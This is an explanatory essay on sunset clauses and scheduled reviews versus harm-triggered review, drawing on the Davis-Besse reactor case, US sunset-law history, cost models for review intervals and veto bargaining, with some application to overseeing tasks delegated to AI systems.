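# Sunset clauses and scheduled review as alternatives to review triggered by harm

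## Two ways to start a review: a threshold or a date

Legislatures, regulators and companies often grant a power or a permission before they know how it will work out. They have two basic ways to make sure the decision is reviewed. They can choose a measure of harm and reopen the decision when that measure crosses a set threshold, or they can set a date and reopen the decision then, whatever the measurements are. The best-known form of the dated method is the sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Anti-terrorism laws, pandemic regulations, tax cuts and the statutes behind state agencies have all included sunset clauses. Anyone who hands work or authority to an AI system now faces the same choice between a threshold and a date.

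### A leak below the limit

Thresholds work badly against harm that grows in small steps. One well-documented case is the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a reactor's cooling system leak up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources. If the leak exceeds that limit, the operator must find and fix the source. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rate at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallon a minute or less until mid-1998, then climbed as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After the operator, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, the rate moved between 0.15 and 0.25, which was at least two and a half times the earlier rate but no more than a quarter of the limit. NRC staff knew of the rise but did not pursue it, because the rate was still far below the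 limit.

Meanwhile, cooling water containing boric acid was seeping through cracked tubes onto the steel lid of the reactor vessel and corroding it. Another sign was that air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning needed it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine job. In March 2002 the company found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid, where the acid had gone through about six inches of carbon steel to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The commission's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

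A fixed review date might not have caught the damage sooner. The inspection that exposed the cavity did have a deadline, but the NRC had asked for it because of cracks at another plant, in South Carolina. The damage could already have been seen during a scheduled refuelling outage in 2000. FirstEnergy had photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and it restarted the plant without finishing the cleaning that its own records reported as done. The threshold could also have been improved. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, any known leak through the wall of the pressurised system would have forced a shutdown, whatever its size, but nobody had identified this one. An NRC task force later recommended action levels that would pick up an adverse trend in leakage. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that a fixed limit on one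 number gave the regulator no reason to look while that number slowly rose.

### Terms

A *trigger* is a condition that starts a review, usually a measure of harm crossing a threshold, such as the limit of 1 gallon a minute. *Creeping harm* is harm that grows in steps too small to set off a trigger.

A *sunset clause* ends a law, power or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. In Colorado, each new advisory committee ends within ten years unless the legislature continues it, according to the General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. A *review clause* sets a date for reviewing a measure but leaves it in force if nobody does the review. Canadian statutes fairly often require a review after a period of time, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze note in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022). Usage varies, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review Clauses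 in EU Legislation* (2018) also counts duties to evaluate and to report as review clauses.

*Renewal*, also called reauthorization, is the decision to keep an expiring measure in force. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a history written for Congress by its research service, describes a 1972 US federal law under which most advisory committees end after two years unless they are formally renewed for another two. A *lapse* occurs when the date passes without renewal. Under the timetable in the Florida Legislature's *Sunset Review Process*, any agency in one group that legislation had not continued was to be abolished on 30 June 2011.

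Legislatures can also make the date less strict. A *stopgap extension* is a short renewal, without changes, that postpones the expiry date. A *transition clause* lets activity already authorised continue for a time after a lapse. A *lookback* is a review of existing regulations to see whether they still work, whether or not they have an expiry date.

Sunset clauses also differ in scale. *There Goes the Sun*, a primer from the Knee Center at West Virginia University, uses "specific sunset provision" for an expiry date on one statute or part of it, and "general sunset law" for a law that puts a whole class of agencies or programmes on a timetable of review and reauthorization.

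### Four devices in order of force

An ordinary rule continues when nobody acts, sometimes for centuries. The Knee Center recounts how the University of Oxford, from 1264, made every candidate for the degree of Master of Arts swear never to be reconciled with one Henry Symeonis. The university considered dropping the oath in 1651, kept it without a clear reason, and abolished it in 1827, when nobody knew why it existed. In 1912 an archivist worked out that Symeonis had been convicted of murdering a student and that the king had pardoned him against the university's wishes. Oxford never had a set date by which it had to justify the oath. Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews set such a date, and how strongly they bind depends on what happens if nobody acts and on who can grant a renewal.

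The weakest form of scheduled review is a duty to report. Those who receive the reports can ignore them, and the reports may contain little information. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, one of the main examples in Molloy and colleagues, required the government to report every two months. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public watchdog, complained that the reports gave minimal detail and did not address how use of the Act's powers had affected equality and human rights.

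A duty to review requires more, since someone has to assess how the measure is working, but the measure continues even if the review is late or poor. Drafters can strengthen the duty by adding a vote, as they did in the Coronavirus Act. Every six months MPs debated a motion that the temporary provisions should not yet expire, and if they had rejected it, ministers would have had to end the provisions within 21 days.

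An expiry date reverses the default, so a measure ends unless those who want to keep it act. How much they have to do depends on who grants the renewal, and it is easier when the body that uses the power can also renew it. The Coronavirus Act was to expire after two years, but one section let ministers postpone the date for any provision by regulation. Parliament's control over such extensions depends on the procedure. Some British regulations need the approval of both Houses, while others stand unless one House objects, which in practice leaves the decision to extend with the minister.

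The strongest device is a power that expires unless someone other than its holder renews it. Three sections of Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 were set to expire on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006, unless both Houses passed a resolution to extend them. The executive could ask for an extension but needed Parliament to approve it.

This ranking reflects formal force and may not hold in practice. When the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew a power to detain foreign nationals indefinitely, four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. A well-staffed review could easily have examined more, even without an expiry date.

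### From Jefferson to Colorado

English statutes carried expiry dates by 1500, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*, and the acts that suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, lasted five months on average between 1689 and 1777. Thomas Jefferson argued for temporary laws on principle in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, saying that the earth belongs to the living and so no generation may bind the next. From a French mortality table he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires at that age. To the objection that a later generation can simply repeal what it dislikes, he answered that the power of repeal "is not an equivalent". Because factions, bribery and unequal representation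 obstruct every proposal, he thought a law of limited duration "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that the same obstacles would block renewal, and that if the laws behind property lapsed, violent struggles would follow over what should replace them. He preferred to infer consent from the absence of dissent, though he welcomed Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens. Madison's objection is strongest where many people have built their plans on a law, and weaker against a narrow power that only the government uses.

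The modern version began in 1969, when the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his book *The End of Liberalism*. He later said he wanted to end vague statutes, not shrink the government. He thought that an agency whose statute was about to expire would have to clarify and codify it in light of ten years' use. William O. Douglas, as head of the US securities regulator, had earlier argued to President Franklin Roosevelt for a ten-year limit on the grounds that older agencies would fall under the control of the industries they regulated. In the 1970s the campaign group Common Cause took up Lowi's idea under the name "sunset", and reformers came to value it for efficiency, which Lowi regretted. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, aimed at its regulatory agencies. By McMurtry's count, 36 states had one by 1982, but 12 of them had stopped using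 theirs by 1990, partly because of cost, lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill to make Congress review nearly every federal programme at least once every ten years, but it never became law.

### When a review counts as real

The number of laws and agencies that sunset clauses have ended is a poor measure of whether the clauses work. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, a survey for Common Cause, called it "the wrong yardstick". Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws, so it had an interest in a more lenient test, but the legal scholar John Finn, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, reached a similar view from studying anti-terrorism law. Finn judges the clauses by whether they produce the promised information and deliberation.

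A review counts as real if it meets three conditions:

- It produces new information, meaning something the deciders did not have when they last decided, such as figures on how often officials used a power or an outside evaluation of what it achieved.
- The body that decides deliberates on that information. A careful staff report that no legislator discusses does not qualify.
- Ending or changing the measure is a live option. This is the hardest condition to observe from outside. Some signs of it are a drafted alternative, an amendment with real support, or a lapse that the deciders could tolerate.

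A renewal that brings no new evidence, no real debate and no change is a *rubber stamp*. Many reviews will fall in between, for example with a good report but a perfunctory vote.

The renewal rate cannot substitute for these conditions, because a reviewer who approves everything can produce the same rate as one who renews only deserving measures. Suppose 95 of every 100 measures deserve to continue. A reviewer who never made a mistake would still renew ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of ten), while one who approved everything would always do so. Ten straight renewals are therefore weak evidence against the reviewer. If only half of the measures deserved to continue, a faultless reviewer would renew ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so the same run would be strong evidence. But nobody knows the true share in advance, since the reviews are meant to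 find it out.

Renewal rates are hard to interpret for other reasons too. An agency that expects a hard review may improve beforehand, as Lowi hoped, and then deserve renewal. The rate also combines different outcomes. The states in Stephens's survey had terminated almost one in five of the nearly 1,500 agencies they reviewed, which implies a renewal rate of about 80 per cent, but they had also modified one in three. The surveillance sections in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were renewed repeatedly, and only the content of each renewal, not the number of renewals, can show whether they were approved without real scrutiny. A lapse alone doesn't show that a review was rigorous either, since a measure can end because the legislature ran out of time.

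### Delegation to AI systems

An *AI delegation* is a decision to let an AI system perform a task or exercise an authority that people held before. A bank might let a model approve small loans, or a benefits office might let one sort claims. Some of the possible harms are sudden, and a review triggered by harm suits those. Others may build up slowly. Supervisors check fewer outputs because the last few hundred were fine, and the employees who could do the work by hand move to other jobs. The supplier replaces the model several times while the permission stays the same, and users bring it harder cases than anyone had in mind at the start. The error rate can stay flat throughout, because it does not measure whether the organisation could still take the task back. Adler and Walker (2020) describe a related problem in *Delegation and Time*. They argue that broad powers Congress once gave to federal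 agencies become authority for later action that the Congress that granted them never anticipated. The parallel is only partial, because a government agency is very different from a piece of software, but in both cases the practical reach of the grant can grow while its wording stays the same. Adler and Walker recommend regular reauthorization, with expiry dates in some areas, and accept that in others the drawbacks of compulsory renewal may outweigh the benefits.

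## When a date catches what a threshold misses

An invented example helps compare the two methods. A benefits office uses software to sort 100,000 claims a year, and at the start 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong. Claimants' circumstances change while the software stays the same, so the error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, reaching 2 + 0.4t per cent after t years. The managers would investigate a rise of one percentage point if they knew about it.

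### A slow rise in errors

If the office sets an alarm for any rise of one percentage point within a year, the alarm never sounds, however high the error rate gets, because the rate rises by only 0.4 points each year. An alarm set at an error rate of 6 per cent sounds only after ten years, since (6 − 2)/0.4 = 10. By then the drift has caused about 20,000 wrong decisions beyond the 2,000 a year that the office accepted at the outset.

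Now suppose reviewers meet every two years and compare the current rate with a *fixed baseline*, a level recorded at the start and used at every review. At the first review, they find a rise of 0.8 points, just under the managers' limit. At the second, in year four, they find a rise of 1.6 points and act. By then, there have been about 3,200 extra wrong decisions.

A fixed review date would achieve nothing without the baseline. Reviewers who compared each result only with the previous one would find 2.8 per cent against 2.0, then 3.6 against 2.8, and so on. Each increase would be 0.8 points, and they would never see a reason to act.

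A better threshold could catch the problem before the reviewers do. An alarm set at 3 per cent would sound after two and a half years, or sooner by chance, but it would also produce false alarms. If the office checks a random 1,000 decisions each month and the true error rate is 2 per cent, about one sample in 50 will still show 3 per cent or more. That gives roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm each year. Managers who tire of false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold, and slow harm can then grow without triggering a review.

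Chance affects the reviewers' figures too. If they compare two samples of 1,000 decisions, it typically shifts the difference by about 0.7 points, so the 0.8 points in year two could easily be noise. But the gap from a fixed baseline keeps widening while that margin hardly grows, and by year four the gap is more than twice the margin. Reviewers can also consider signs that the alarm doesn't measure, such as the frequent cleaning of the air coolers at Davis-Besse.

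### A test on drifting data

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled with triggered retraining in 3,933 simulation runs. Each policy had to keep a simple classifier accurate while the pattern in its data changed, using at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy retrained the model on a fixed schedule, another when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third when a statistical detector found that the error rate had changed.

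The schedule did best when the change was gradual and the model stayed frozen between retrainings. On artificial data, its accuracy after the change began was 71.2 per cent, against 61.4 for the threshold, 55.2 for the detector and 50.1 for a model that was never retrained. When the change was abrupt, the schedule was also about 9 points more accurate than either trigger.

The threshold triggered retraining too often and the detector too rarely. Dasari had set the threshold at an error rate of 27 per cent, a little above the normal 23.8, so chance variation kept pushing the rate over it. Across the runs with a frozen model, the threshold policy used between 66 and 77 per cent of its retrainings before the real change arrived. Under gradual change, the detector used only 30 per cent of its budget, because a slow rise never produced the sharp contrast that its test required. The threshold policy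 did much better under abrupt change when each retraining took longer. No new retraining could start while one was in progress, so many false alarms had no effect.

Triggers did slightly better when the data alternated between two patterns, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the model learned from every new example, the choice of policy made no practical difference. The results come from a linear classifier that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and Dasari expects that slower feedback would hurt the triggers further. The results are also about retraining rather than review, and a scheduled retraining always replaces the model, while a scheduled review may change nothing.

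### How long to wait between reviews

The best interval depends on what a review costs and how fast the harm grows. Let c be the cost of one review, τ the number of years between reviews, and g the amount by which the annual cost of harm rises each year. Assume for now that every review finds the harm and resets it to zero. If g is £20,000, the harm costs £20,000 a year one year after a review and £40,000 a year two years after it.

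Between reviews the yearly cost of harm climbs in a straight line from zero to gτ, so its average is gτ/2. The cost of reviewing, spread over the interval, is c/τ a year. The average yearly cost is therefore

c/τ + gτ/2

Frequent reviews make c/τ large and rare ones make gτ/2 large. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −c/τ² + g/2 = 0, which gives

τ = √(2c/g)

With a review cost of £40,000 and g at £20,000, the best interval is √(80,000/20,000) = 2 years. The office then spends £20,000 a year on reviews and loses £20,000 a year to harm, a total of £40,000. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total to £50,000, only 25 per cent more. An estimate of g that is four times too low only doubles the interval, because the formula takes a square root. A rough estimate is therefore often good enough, unless the harm is irreversible or accelerates.

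Machine learning researchers face much the same problem. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining a model against the cost of using a stale one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also includes future performance in the calculation, which is the difficult part in any field because g is a forecast.

A review can also come too early. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models an employer who can review a worker once before a project ends. Waiting gives the employer better evidence of the worker's effort but leaves less future work to offer as a reward. In the model, a review held almost at the start is worse than none because it yields hardly any information. A regulator's problem is different, but the benefits office has a similar difficulty in year two, when chance could explain the rise.

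### Reviews that miss the harm

Real reviews often fail to act. Let p be the probability that a review acts on a harm that exists when it takes place, and assume for now that each review succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the harm begins at a random moment, the next review comes τ/2 years later on average. The expected number of failed reviews before a successful one is 1/p − 1, and each failure adds τ years. The mean delay between the start of the harm and action is

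τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2)

A yearly review with p = 0.1 leads to action after 9.5 years on average. A review every two years with p = 0.5 leads to action after 3 years on average, although it happens half as often. The yearly review would need a p of about 0.29 to match that average.

If the harm grows steadily from the moment it begins, total harm rises with the square of the delay, and the weak yearly review allows about ten times as much of it as the stronger review held every two years.

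The same reasoning shows how much a better review is worth. When harm carries over from each failed review to the next, the average yearly cost is c/τ + gτ(2 − p)/(2p), which comes to √(2cg(2 − p)/p) at the best interval. The factor (2 − p)/p is 19 when p is 0.1 and 3 when p is 0.5. If paying more for each review raised p from 0.1 to 0.5, an organisation could therefore pay about six times as much per review and still break even. An office with money for more reviewing should usually spend it on access to data or on outside evaluators before it schedules more perfunctory reviews.

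It is optimistic to assume that reviews are independent, because the same people often review the same measure with the same template and miss the harm again for the same reason. Suppose half of all reviewing bodies have a probability p of 0.9 of detecting the harm at each review, and the other half have a p of 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but with two-yearly reviews the mean delay rises from 3 years to about 10, because the good bodies take just over a year on average and the poor ones take 19. Harm would survive five reviews in a row about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if every review had an independent one in two chance of detecting it. If some bodies can never detect the harm, extra review dates won't help with the measures they oversee, but a new reviewer, a new source of data or a different question might.

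Failures can also be correlated in a way that makes the delay shorter than the formula predicts, because reviewers who keep good records may be more likely to succeed at each review.

### Police patrols, fire alarms and event-based control

A well-known argument for triggers comes from political science. McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, and relies on them to report problems.

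In *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture at MIT, Magazinnik explains why legislators who want to be re-elected would prefer fire alarms. Interest groups do the monitoring, and legislators spend their time on problems that their constituents care about and for which they can claim credit. On this view, Congress can hold agencies to account without patrolling much. Patrols and fire alarms correspond only loosely to dates and thresholds, since a patrol need not follow a calendar and a fire alarm is usually a complaint, not a measurement. But scheduled reviews, like patrols, take up time even when nothing is wrong.

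Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, examined when a legislature can trust an alarm raised by a third party. They accept that direct monitoring is expensive and undoes some of the gain from delegating. But an informed third party may have its own reasons to mislead, so legislators need to know something about its motives before they can learn from it. When harm grows slowly, there may also be no informed third party. A claimant wrongly refused benefits may well complain, but she knows only her own case, and nobody outside the benefits office can see the error rate rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

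Control engineering offers a more exact case for triggers. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied how to keep a randomly wandering quantity close to zero. A periodic controller corrects it every h units of time. An event-based controller resets it when it has strayed a distance d from zero in either direction.

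The comparison uses the average squared error. In suitable units, the expected squared error t units of time after a reset is t, so a controller that resets the quantity at fixed intervals of h leaves an average of h/2. An event-based controller that resets the quantity whenever the error reaches d in either direction acts once every d² units on average and leaves d²/6. If both make the same number of corrections, d² equals h, and the periodic method leaves three times as much squared error. A conventional periodic controller, which holds its correction steady between samples instead of resetting the quantity at once, leaves 4.7 times as much as the event-based one. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports that the event-based method also performs better in a class of more complicated, second-order systems.

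The trigger does better than a schedule because a schedule wastes corrections when the quantity is already near zero. But this result depends on monitoring the quantity continuously, or at least very often, and the calculation counts only the corrections, not the monitoring. A regulator who must pay for an investigation to learn the current level of harm doesn't get this advantage. The quantity in the model also varies randomly, without any trend. If it rose steadily, with no randomness, it would reach the limit after the same time in every round, and the trigger would be identical to a schedule.

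Where harm is easy to measure, the interval formula provides a good trigger. At the best interval, the harm accumulated since the last review, gτ²/2, equals the cost of a review, c. An office that can add up the harm as it occurs can therefore hold a review whenever the total since the last one reaches c, without estimating g. With the figures above, that happens at £40,000, after two years. If the harm grew four times as fast, the trigger would bring the review forward to one year, while a fixed date would leave it at two.

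Dasari's triggers performed worse because they relied on a noisy error rate and could easily waste a limited budget, while Åström and Bernhardsson's had perfect measurements. How well the trigger's measure tracks the problem explains much of the disagreement between the two results. When engineers understand the deterioration well, the choice between fixed dates and a threshold may matter little. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites earlier work on single structural components in which regular inspection dates and a fixed threshold both cost nearly as little as the optimal plan. The threshold applied to a calculated probability of failure, so it could trigger an inspection before damage was visible.

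### Choosing a method, or using both

Scheduled reviews work better when harm grows slowly, is expensive to measure, or may appear where nobody thought to monitor. They need a fixed baseline and reviewers who are reasonably likely to act. Triggers work better when harm is sudden, when it can be measured cheaply and accurately, or when the people affected can recognise it and have a reason to report it truthfully. Without a trigger, a serious fault that appears the day after a two-yearly review would wait almost two years for the next one.

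Anyone who knows the date of a review can prepare for it, which Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call "window dressing". In their model, a regulator inspects a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on the firm's effort. Fixed dates work best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections work best when it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard. When both aims matter, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a set period after an inspection, then inspect some firms at once and the rest at random times. A dated review of a body that can easily make itself look better beforehand should therefore include some unannounced checks.

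Triggers have a similar weakness when the party under review controls the measurements. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that if events trigger outside reviews of an AI company's internal systems, evaluators depend on the company to report those events. They add that some triggers, such as a serious incident, come only after harm has occurred. They would prefer evaluators to be present continuously. Where that is not yet feasible, they recommend periodic reviews as a baseline, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes.

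The strongest argument for using both scheduled review and a harm threshold is that they tend to fail in different circumstances. If the benefits office kept its 6 per cent alarm alongside the two-yearly review, the reviewers would deal with the slow drift in year four, and the alarm would catch a faulty update that pushed the error rate to 10 per cent overnight. The two can also be coordinated. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model an inspector and a party that can report its own breaches. They find that the best arrangement uses periodic inspections but suspends them while the party is reporting a breach.

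If the office combines the methods, it has to pay for both the monitoring and the reviews, and the dated review adds little if harm is always sudden and visible. The case for combining them also rests more on argument than on evidence. Dasari did not test a combination, and Charnock and colleagues base their recommendation on judgement rather than experimental results. Pesticide regulation uses both methods and offers a practical comparison. In any combination, a review triggered by an alarm should keep the original baseline. If the office reset the baseline to 3 per cent after one alarm and 4 per cent after the next, its scheduled reviewers would again miss the drift.

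## What expiry changes: who has to act, and who gains

Reviewers who find a problem still have to persuade somebody to act. How much a sunset clause helps them depends on who can block a decision and how they feel about letting the measure lapse.

### Three veto holders

Suppose a surveillance power can change only if a lower house, an upper house and a president all agree. Each is a *veto holder*, because it can block a decision alone. The upper house and the president like the power as it is, but the lower house wants to narrow it.

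If the power is permanent, the other two institutions whose approval a bill needs will reject any reform the lower house passes. But if the power expires this year, they need the lower house's vote to keep it, so the lower house can end it by doing nothing, even though nobody has changed their mind.

How much the lower house gains depends on how it views a lapse. Suppose the scope of the power runs from 0 (no power) to 10 (the present version), and each veto holder wants an outcome as close as possible to its ideal. The upper house and the president want 10, and the lower house wants 4. A lapse would leave the scope at 0, 4 points from the lower house's ideal, so the lower house will accept any renewal up to 8, which is also 4 points away. If the supporters write the renewal bill, they will offer about 8. If the lower house writes it, the supporters will accept 4, since they prefer that to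 nothing. Bargaining should therefore end between 4 and 8, while a permanent law would have stayed at 10.

If the lower house instead wants 6, full renewal is 4 points from its ideal and a lapse is 6 points away, so it would rather renew the whole power than lose it. If the supporters write the bill, they keep everything they had. A sunset clause therefore helps critics most when they could tolerate a lapse or when they control the text of the renewal, but it may achieve nothing if they regard a lapse as a disaster.

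*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the first US Congress over whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. Madison, who rejected Jefferson's idea that every law should expire, proposed an expiry date for this one and won. More than two centuries later, a Patriot Act power to collect phone records was about to lapse. *A beautiful sunset (provision) for NSA surveillance*, an opinion article in The Hill, observed that the power's defenders were negotiating because it would now end unless Congress renewed it.

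### Deciding in stages

Gersen bases much of his case for temporary laws on uncertainty. A legislature can act now on poor information and decide again when it knows more, much as venture capitalists pay a new company in instalments and can stop at each stage. He thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks. People often overestimate a danger soon after a vivid event, and politicians may be unable to resist the demand for action, but a temporary law at least postpones the long-term commitment. He also expects lobbyists to be more truthful with legislators whose votes they will need again.

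Gersen finds that a temporary law can take more or less total effort than a permanent one, but more of the work falls on whoever is in office when it expires. He separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of defending it against repeal or amendment. A temporary law is usually easier to enact at first, and a short one needs little defence because its opponents may as well wait for it to end. Its supporters then have to repeat the work of enactment to renew it. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) cites a study in which temporary laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs.

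The benefit of expiry depends on how often the original decisions were wrong. Suppose a legislature has 100 measures, of which 20 are bad, and only has time to reconsider 40, chosen at random. It decides those 40 correctly and ignores the other 60. If the measures are permanent, about 12 bad ones stay in force. If they all expire, the legislature gets rid of those 12 but also loses about 48 good ones.

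More generally, let b be the share of measures that are bad, H the cost of keeping a bad one and L the cost of losing a good one. Expiry is the better default for measures that nobody reconsiders when

bH > (1 − b)L

With b at 0.2, expiry is the better default only if keeping a bad measure does more than four times as much harm as losing a good one. This agrees with Gersen's view that temporary laws are better than permanent ones where first decisions are likely to be wrong, and worse where they are likely to be right. Supporters also demand attention as an expiry date approaches, so the legislature may ignore fewer measures. But if it renews the remaining 60 in bulk without looking at them, it keeps the 12 bad ones and gains nothing.

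Gersen accepts that legislators may scrutinise a bill less because it is temporary, and may ignore what they learn later. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring workers from targeted groups, and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax exclusion for employer-provided group legal services expire in 1992. He concludes from such cases that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

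### Bargaining with the executive

Legislators may also be wrong about how officials will use a power. As Congress passes fewer laws, agencies stretch old ones to cover new problems. Adler and Walker worry that agencies will use old grants of authority for purposes Congress never foresaw, and they point out that the usual remedies address the breadth of a grant and not its age. US courts may refuse to read a vague statute as authority for a major policy, and Congress can cancel individual rules, as it did with 14 major ones from the end of the Obama administration. Neither remedy requires today's legislators to decide whether they would still grant the power.

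The original grant of power needed the agreement of three veto holders, the two houses of Congress and the president. Once an agency has the power, a president who likes a new use of it can veto any bill to stop that use, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of both houses. The new use can therefore survive with the support of the president and a little over a third of one house. If the power expires, the agency needs all three veto holders to agree again. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, makes a similar argument about the 2001 and 2002 laws that authorised military force, concluding that expiry dates would almost certainly have produced a narrower counter-terrorism authorisation over time. Nobody can test that claim directly, and it assumes that Congress would have used the renewals to bargain.

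Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, find the same kind of bargaining in US state government. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and its policies drift towards the governor's preferences. The legislature can't easily threaten the agency's funding, because the agency usually belongs to a larger department and few people would believe a threat to the whole department's budget. The governor also has better information, because legislators work part-time in 47 of the 50 states, by Baugus and Bose's count. A sunset review lets the legislature threaten a single agency rather than the whole department, and a Texas senator quoted in the paper says that with it "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact".

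The threat of expiry works only if legislators sometimes carry it out. In the 11 states that Baugus and Bose examined, 104 of the 505 boards and laws under review ended. Without Ohio, which reviews many small committees, the share was about 11 per cent. Texas let its dental licensing board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that the legislature wanted. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* likewise concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The terminations show that the threat is real, but Baugus and Bose rely mainly on what legislators say to support the claim that agencies change their policies in response.

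Legislators can also use this bargaining power to collect favours, which economists call rent-seeking. Kysar's main example is "tax extenders", short-lived US tax breaks that Congress repeatedly renews. Legislators can let a tax break expire by doing nothing, so the threat is more convincing than a threat to repeal a permanent one, and the beneficiaries keep paying lobbyists and contributing to campaigns. One member of Congress, asked why the breaks were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar cites an estimate that the breaks are worth about $30 billion a year to "a few special interests". She therefore recommends a presumption against temporary laws, though a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. The legal scholar George Yin objects that legislators can extract just as much by threatening repeal or by offering other laws. Baugus and Bose expected rent-seeking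 to be the main purpose of state sunset reviews, but in many states they found weak or no evidence of it. Their finding is compatible with Kysar's, since a tax break that comes up every year or two is worth far more to its beneficiaries than a licensing board that legislators review once a decade.

### Expiring powers and expiring safeguards

Who an expiry date protects depends on what happens if nobody acts. Letting a power or permission expire restores the earlier limits on whoever held it, while letting a safeguard expire removes protection. If the three veto holders had to renew a limit on pollution, any one of them could end it by refusing to agree.

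Congress passed the US ban on certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it lapsed in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Its opponents did not need to win a vote for repeal. A 2025 US executive order that told agencies to put expiry dates on energy regulations gives the same advantage to opponents of any of those regulations that protect consumers or the environment. A regulated industry is likely to know when a safeguard expires and needs to persuade only one veto holder to block renewal, while the people the safeguard protects are often numerous and scattered and may not know that a renewal is due.

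A drafter can tell powers from safeguards by asking what would become legal or illegal if the measure lapsed. The measure is a power if the police could no longer tap certain phones, and a safeguard if a factory could discharge more waste. This test does not settle whether the measure is a good one. Many gun owners saw the weapons ban as a loss of freedom, and supporters of surveillance powers regard them as protection against attack.

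Who gains from expiry also depends on what the law was before the act. Suppose a police force uses face recognition and no law restricts it. The legislature then passes an act that allows face recognition only with a warrant and expires after five years. The act reads like a grant of power, but if it lapsed, the police could return to unrestricted use. Drafters can avoid this by making the restriction permanent and letting only the permission expire. They should also make any duty to keep records or publish reports last at least as long as the power it covers.

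Public spending raises the same issue. Congress has to approve about a third of the US federal budget every year, and Gersen regards this "discretionary" spending as similar to temporary legislation. Most of the rest continues under standing law. A new majority can end an annual programme by leaving it out of the next budget, but it must pass a repeal to end a permanent one. Permanent funding therefore protects people who depend on a programme when power changes hands, but it protects wasteful programmes equally well.

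### Berman's paradox

Even when the measure is a power, an expiry date may make matters worse. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that legislators who worry about civil liberties insist on a sunset clause and thereby help a harsh law to pass. The law then stays in force past its expiry date, so the clause has helped to entrench the mistake it was meant to correct. She argues that the later review fails because advocates of sunset clauses misjudge how the world will have changed by the expiry date and overlook the president's outsized role in counter-terrorism policy. When a president warns that a lapse would endanger the public, critics become more afraid of letting the law lapse and will accept a broader renewal.

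Whether the paradox holds depends on how much the clause helps a law to pass and how often legislators renew it. Suppose a harmful power has a 40 per cent chance of passing as a permanent law and a 60 per cent chance with a five-year sunset clause. If nobody ever repeals the permanent version, it can be expected to cause 0.4 × 20 = 8 years of harm over the next two decades. If each renewal of the temporary version succeeds with probability r, and a lapse is final, the expected figure is

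0.6 × 5 × (1 + r + r² + r³)

This comes to about 10.3 years when r is 0.9, so the sunset clause makes things worse, but 6.5 years when r is 0.6, so the clause helps. The two versions break even when r is about 0.73. If the clause did not affect the chance of passage, it could only reduce the harm. The calculation leaves out renewals that narrow the power, which would also count in the clause's favour.

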